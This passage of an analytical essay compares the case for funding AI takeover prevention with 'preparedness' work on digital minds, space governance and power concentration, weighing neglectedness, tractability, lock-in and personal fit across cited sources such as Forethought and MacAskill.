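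However, the ratio depends heavily on what counts as preparedness. Governments, courts and universities already do a great deal to protect democracy, and counting even a small part of that would reverse the comparison. Forethought responds that very few of the people doing this work focus on the danger of AI-enabled military coups. A Coefficient Giving grant programme is another borderline case. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a plan to spend $10–30 million on making sure AI advances improve health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Counting it would add a lot to the preparedness total, but it has little to do with space treaties or the rights of digital minds.

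If takeover funding more than triples in a year, logarithmic returns imply that the next dollar does less than a third as much good. Money may also no longer be the main constraint. *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find good projects. It predicts that a new hire would direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post may overstate the job's importance to attract applicants, but Coefficient Giving also says elsewhere that staff time is its main constraint and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

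If so, a small donor adds less to takeover prevention than the importance of the problem suggests, while a good founder or grantmaker adds more. Little of the large safety budgets reaches preparedness, either. Forethought expected that there would be many areas of work on F that Open Philanthropy would not want to fund, which makes other donors' money more valuable there.

### Why preparedness may be harder

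The neglect of preparedness work is a reason to fund it only if the money achieves something. Forethought guesses that work on F is also 10 to 100 times less tractable. This is its least certain guess, and it admits that if its case fails, this guess is probably the reason.

Other preparation is harder than takeover prevention partly because the public demands it less. Most people don't want to die, so showing them that AI could kill them may be enough to win their support for preventing takeover. Few people already care how anyone uses other solar systems, so advocates have to create that concern. Some people will resist other preparation. For instance, owners of AI systems may prefer that those systems have no welfare rights, even if rights would be better in the long run.

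Demand isn't weak for every kind of preparedness, though. 80,000 Hours argues that preventing extreme power concentration is in the interests of almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, who could lose out to a smaller group. In the written discussion that Tremlett announced, David Moss suggested that promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing risks from AI, but said his initial research did not support this.

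Preparedness also has fewer measures that one actor can carry out alone. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or fund alignment research without anyone's permission, but the most obvious measures on AI rights, space governance and collective decision-making need regulation, often across borders. Takeover prevention that depends on a moratorium has the same difficulty, so this argument favours alignment research over preparedness more clearly than it favours Colbourn's campaign for one.

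Some challenges will arrive late, when AI systems may do most of the work on them. Birnbaum argues, for example, that if an important insight into the theory of consciousness is within reach now, future AI systems will probably find it anyway, with better tools. In the near term, the question may be too hard to answer. He went to a conference on AI welfare thinking that digital minds might be a top priority, and left thinking that the stakes could be enormous but the available interventions were weaker than he had assumed. Researchers have no reliable test for consciousness, so they can't tell whether a given policy makes an AI system's life better or worse.

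Forethought accepts a large discount for late challenges, and adds that the expected value can still be very high even after a 90% cut. That is true, but in the earlier example a 90% cut would turn the 3:1 weighting into 30:1, which would make the existing split about right.

Lack of time may be the most serious of these difficulties. AI safety and AI governance took many years to become established fields, and superintelligence could arrive before preparedness becomes one. Forethought thinks preparedness looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. Coefficient Giving says transformative AI may come within the next few years. If that is right, preparedness work that could soon influence a decision, such as drafting a clause for a treaty already under negotiation, makes more sense than building a new academic discipline.

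### Why it may be more tractable than it looks

Forethought's most general argument for optimism is that tractability varies less than importance or neglectedness. In its baseline case, each doubling of resources solves about 10% of a problem. If the problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. If it were ten times more tractable, a single doubling would nearly solve it. Problems that seem at all tractable therefore often differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100.

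This argument fits badly with the upper end of Forethought's guess. If takeover is a baseline problem and work on F is 100 times less tractable, each doubling of resources for F solves 0.1% of the problem, and 1,000 times the resources would solve only about 1%. Either takeover is far more tractable than a typical problem, or the upper end of the guess makes preparedness close to hopeless. The lower end is easier to defend. Doublings are also cheap in a small field, where five of them take funding from $10 million to $320 million.

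It is also hard to be confident that an area is hopeless when hardly anyone has explored it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that work on AI rights is as tractable as takeover prevention and an 80% chance that it achieves nothing. Its expected tractability is then a fifth of takeover prevention's, and a small study to find out which is true could be very valuable. With five such areas and independent chances, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was tractable. But many of the areas depend on international agreement, so the chances are probably not independent. Critics made the same objection to counting alignment methods separately.

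A few opportunities seem easy because nobody is paying attention yet. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests adding a clause to new space laws or treaties that makes travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement. MacAskill thinks an advocate might get such a clause accepted without much resistance. In the debate-week discussion, Tyler John somewhat cynically described attempts to steer the long-run future as long-term power grabs, and thought they face less competition when they don't shift power until the future. But governments may accept the clause because they don't take it seriously, and drop it once distant resources come within reach.

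MacAskill is optimistic mainly because of the history of AI safety. He told 80,000 Hours that he attended seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them "pie-in-the-sky". People who wanted to reduce takeover risk then had almost nowhere to work or donate except the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Years of research and new organisations changed that, and he now thinks he was wrong to be so sceptical.

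The example of AI safety shows that a speculative subject can become a field with jobs, money and influence. It is weaker evidence on whether the field has solved its problem, because nobody has measured how much AI safety work has lowered p. It is also a favourable example, since people rarely remember the speculative subjects that never became fields. And AI safety had more than a decade to grow, while preparedness may not have that long.

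Alignment researchers can't study a superintelligence, so they work on smaller versions of the problem in today's models. Forethought thinks the same approach would suit several other challenges in preparing for AI. For example, researchers could study how AI already affects people's beliefs, or which values developers should give current models. Governments will also soon have to decide who owns what a company mines from an asteroid, and their decision may set a precedent for much larger claims.

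### Whether the effects would last

During the debate week, Mogensen worried that changes to values and institutions may fade unless something soon locks them in. This worry applies even if preparedness work succeeds at first. For example, a later government can repeal a law.

MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He suggests lock-in could happen if AGI enforces an institution's rules indefinitely or keeps a ruler alive, or if whoever settles star systems first can keep them because they are much easier to defend than to attack. Earlier work can have a lasting effect by influencing the lock-in event, even if it wouldn't last by itself. For instance, norms about digital rights might shape the terms on which governments later fix those rights permanently.

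This reply is plausible, but the work's value depends on two uncertain conditions. If lock-in has a 40% chance of happening this century, and a reform has a 25% chance of surviving long enough to influence it, the reform keeps only 10% of the value it would have if its effects were certain to last. Birnbaum gives a reason to expect the reform's chance of survival to be low. Concern for digital minds requires almost no sacrifice today, and he suspects that it may collapse once AI threatens people's jobs. He also gives a reason to expect early reforms to last, which he credits to Mogensen. Factory farming may persist largely because it became entrenched before people thought seriously about it, and early norms about AI could be just as hard to dislodge.

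The long-term benefits of takeover prevention can also fade. Mogensen acknowledged that surviving this century leads to lasting safety only if the danger then passes. If each later century carried a 50% risk of catastrophe, civilisation would last only about one more century on average, and avoiding takeover now would gain little. Anyone who applies the discount to preparedness should check whether their case for takeover work already assumes that the danger will pass.

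Some preparedness measures are designed to be temporary. MacAskill recommends that major new laws expire after a set period unless legislators renew them, especially on questions such as AI rights where nobody yet knows the right answer. The aim would be to prevent an early mistake from becoming permanent, so it would matter more that later governments kept setting expiry dates than that any particular law survived.

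### What preparedness work has achieved so far

Field-building has produced the clearest results so far. *Digital Minds in 2025* describes a new consortium of three funders that pays for research fellowships, career changes and projects on law and governance. The same review says that a growing number of researchers, AI developers and funders began taking the subject seriously that year. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026) reports several conferences in early 2026 and a significant expansion of research training. But *A Starting Guide to Digital Minds* notes that the field still lacks much of the infrastructure of older fields.

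These accounts measure attention to the field, and they come from people who work in it or promote it. Expert support has the same limitation, because people who specialise in a subject will usually favour more meetings and funding for it. In interviews for *Digital Minds Governance* (2026), all 25 of the experts who discussed international coordination among experts thought it robustly positive.

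Evidence that preparedness work has changed a law or a company's conduct would be worth much more. On digital minds, Birnbaum describes an Anthropic approach in which a model, when asked, says it doesn't know whether it is conscious, and he asks whether there are better alternatives. His account doesn't show that outside research led to this approach, or that the approach will affect how anyone treats AI systems later. He also lists policies AI companies could adopt, such as letting models leave a conversation or preserving their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but he cites no measured benefit from any of them.

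Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, provides some indirect evidence. MacAskill discusses it in *How to Make the Future Better*. Its founders began with interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent terms started five years later, and those terms came into force four years after that. The temporary status of the first deal helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Interim agreements, one of the tools MacAskill recommends, succeeded in this case, but satellites gave no country the chance to dominate all the others, and the process took nine years.

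The evidence that preparedness work achieves lasting results is weak, but so is the evidence that it fails, because most of the work is only a few years old and many of the developments it targets, such as the settlement of other star systems, haven't happened yet. Takeover research has an advantage because an experiment can show within days that a training method changes a model, even if nobody knows how that affects the probability of takeover.

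Work on power concentration could narrow this gap. 80,000 Hours proposes training AI systems to follow the law, testing whether their specifications would allow them to help with a power grab, and auditing them for secret loyalties. Researchers could score a model's refusals to help with a coup much as Chen and colleagues scored sycophancy. Alignment audits would also make takeover less likely, so a donor with a high p has a second reason to fund them.

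Preparedness can also do harm. MacAskill warns that he hasn't vetted his list of ideas deeply and expects many of them to turn out misguided or even counterproductive. 80,000 Hours describes ways that work on power concentration could backfire. Publicity could prompt ambitious people to try to seize power, or start a scramble in which each group tries to do so before its rivals. Government oversight might prevent a coup by a company but make one by officials easier. A calculation that gives preparedness a small positive weight should subtract the expected harm, and the result may be negative for some projects.

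### One person's choice and a whole field's

The split rule describes how a whole field should divide its effort. A person who thinks the best split is 3:1 in favor of alignment over preparedness should look at how the field is split now and work wherever they would add most, rather than divide their own week in that ratio.

A person's skills can easily change which area they should choose. Suppose 3,000 people work on preventing takeover and 100 on preparedness, with weights of 3:1. An additional person of average ability would do ten times as much good in preparedness as in takeover prevention. But someone who would be 20 times as productive in alignment research as in preparedness should still choose alignment. Differences that large are plausible, since a specialist in the internal workings of neural networks may have almost nothing to contribute to space law.

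Reaching a 3:1 split without hiring anyone new would mean moving about 675 of the 3,100 people. A field of 100 could not absorb that many at once, and if they all tried to move in the same year, most would probably find no useful job. The tenfold advantage applies to the next few people who join and shrinks as more follow. 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk of power concentration in mind without working on it directly, partly because jobs are scarce and clumsy work could backfire.

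Forethought thinks personal fit will often decide whether people should work on survival or flourishing. It expects preparedness work to suit generalists who take unusual ethical ideas seriously and can work in a field without settled methods. MacAskill says this is part of why he chose preparedness. His choice is therefore weak evidence about what an engineer should do, even one who thinks takeover is as likely as he does.

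Personal fit matters much less for money. A $10,000 donation is too small to noticeably change the returns in either area, so all of it should usually go to the better opportunity. A foundation with $1 billion would fully fund the best preparedness projects long before it ran out of money, so it has to divide its budget. Both may also need to consider how other funders will react. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for an alignment project anyway, the effect of a small donor funding it first depends on how Coefficient spends the money it saves.

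Forethought advises many people to build up skills or savings until preparedness work offers more good opportunities. This advice is hard to reconcile with short timelines. Someone who expects transformative AI within three years and spends four years preparing for a career in AI rights may finish after governments have made the important decisions.
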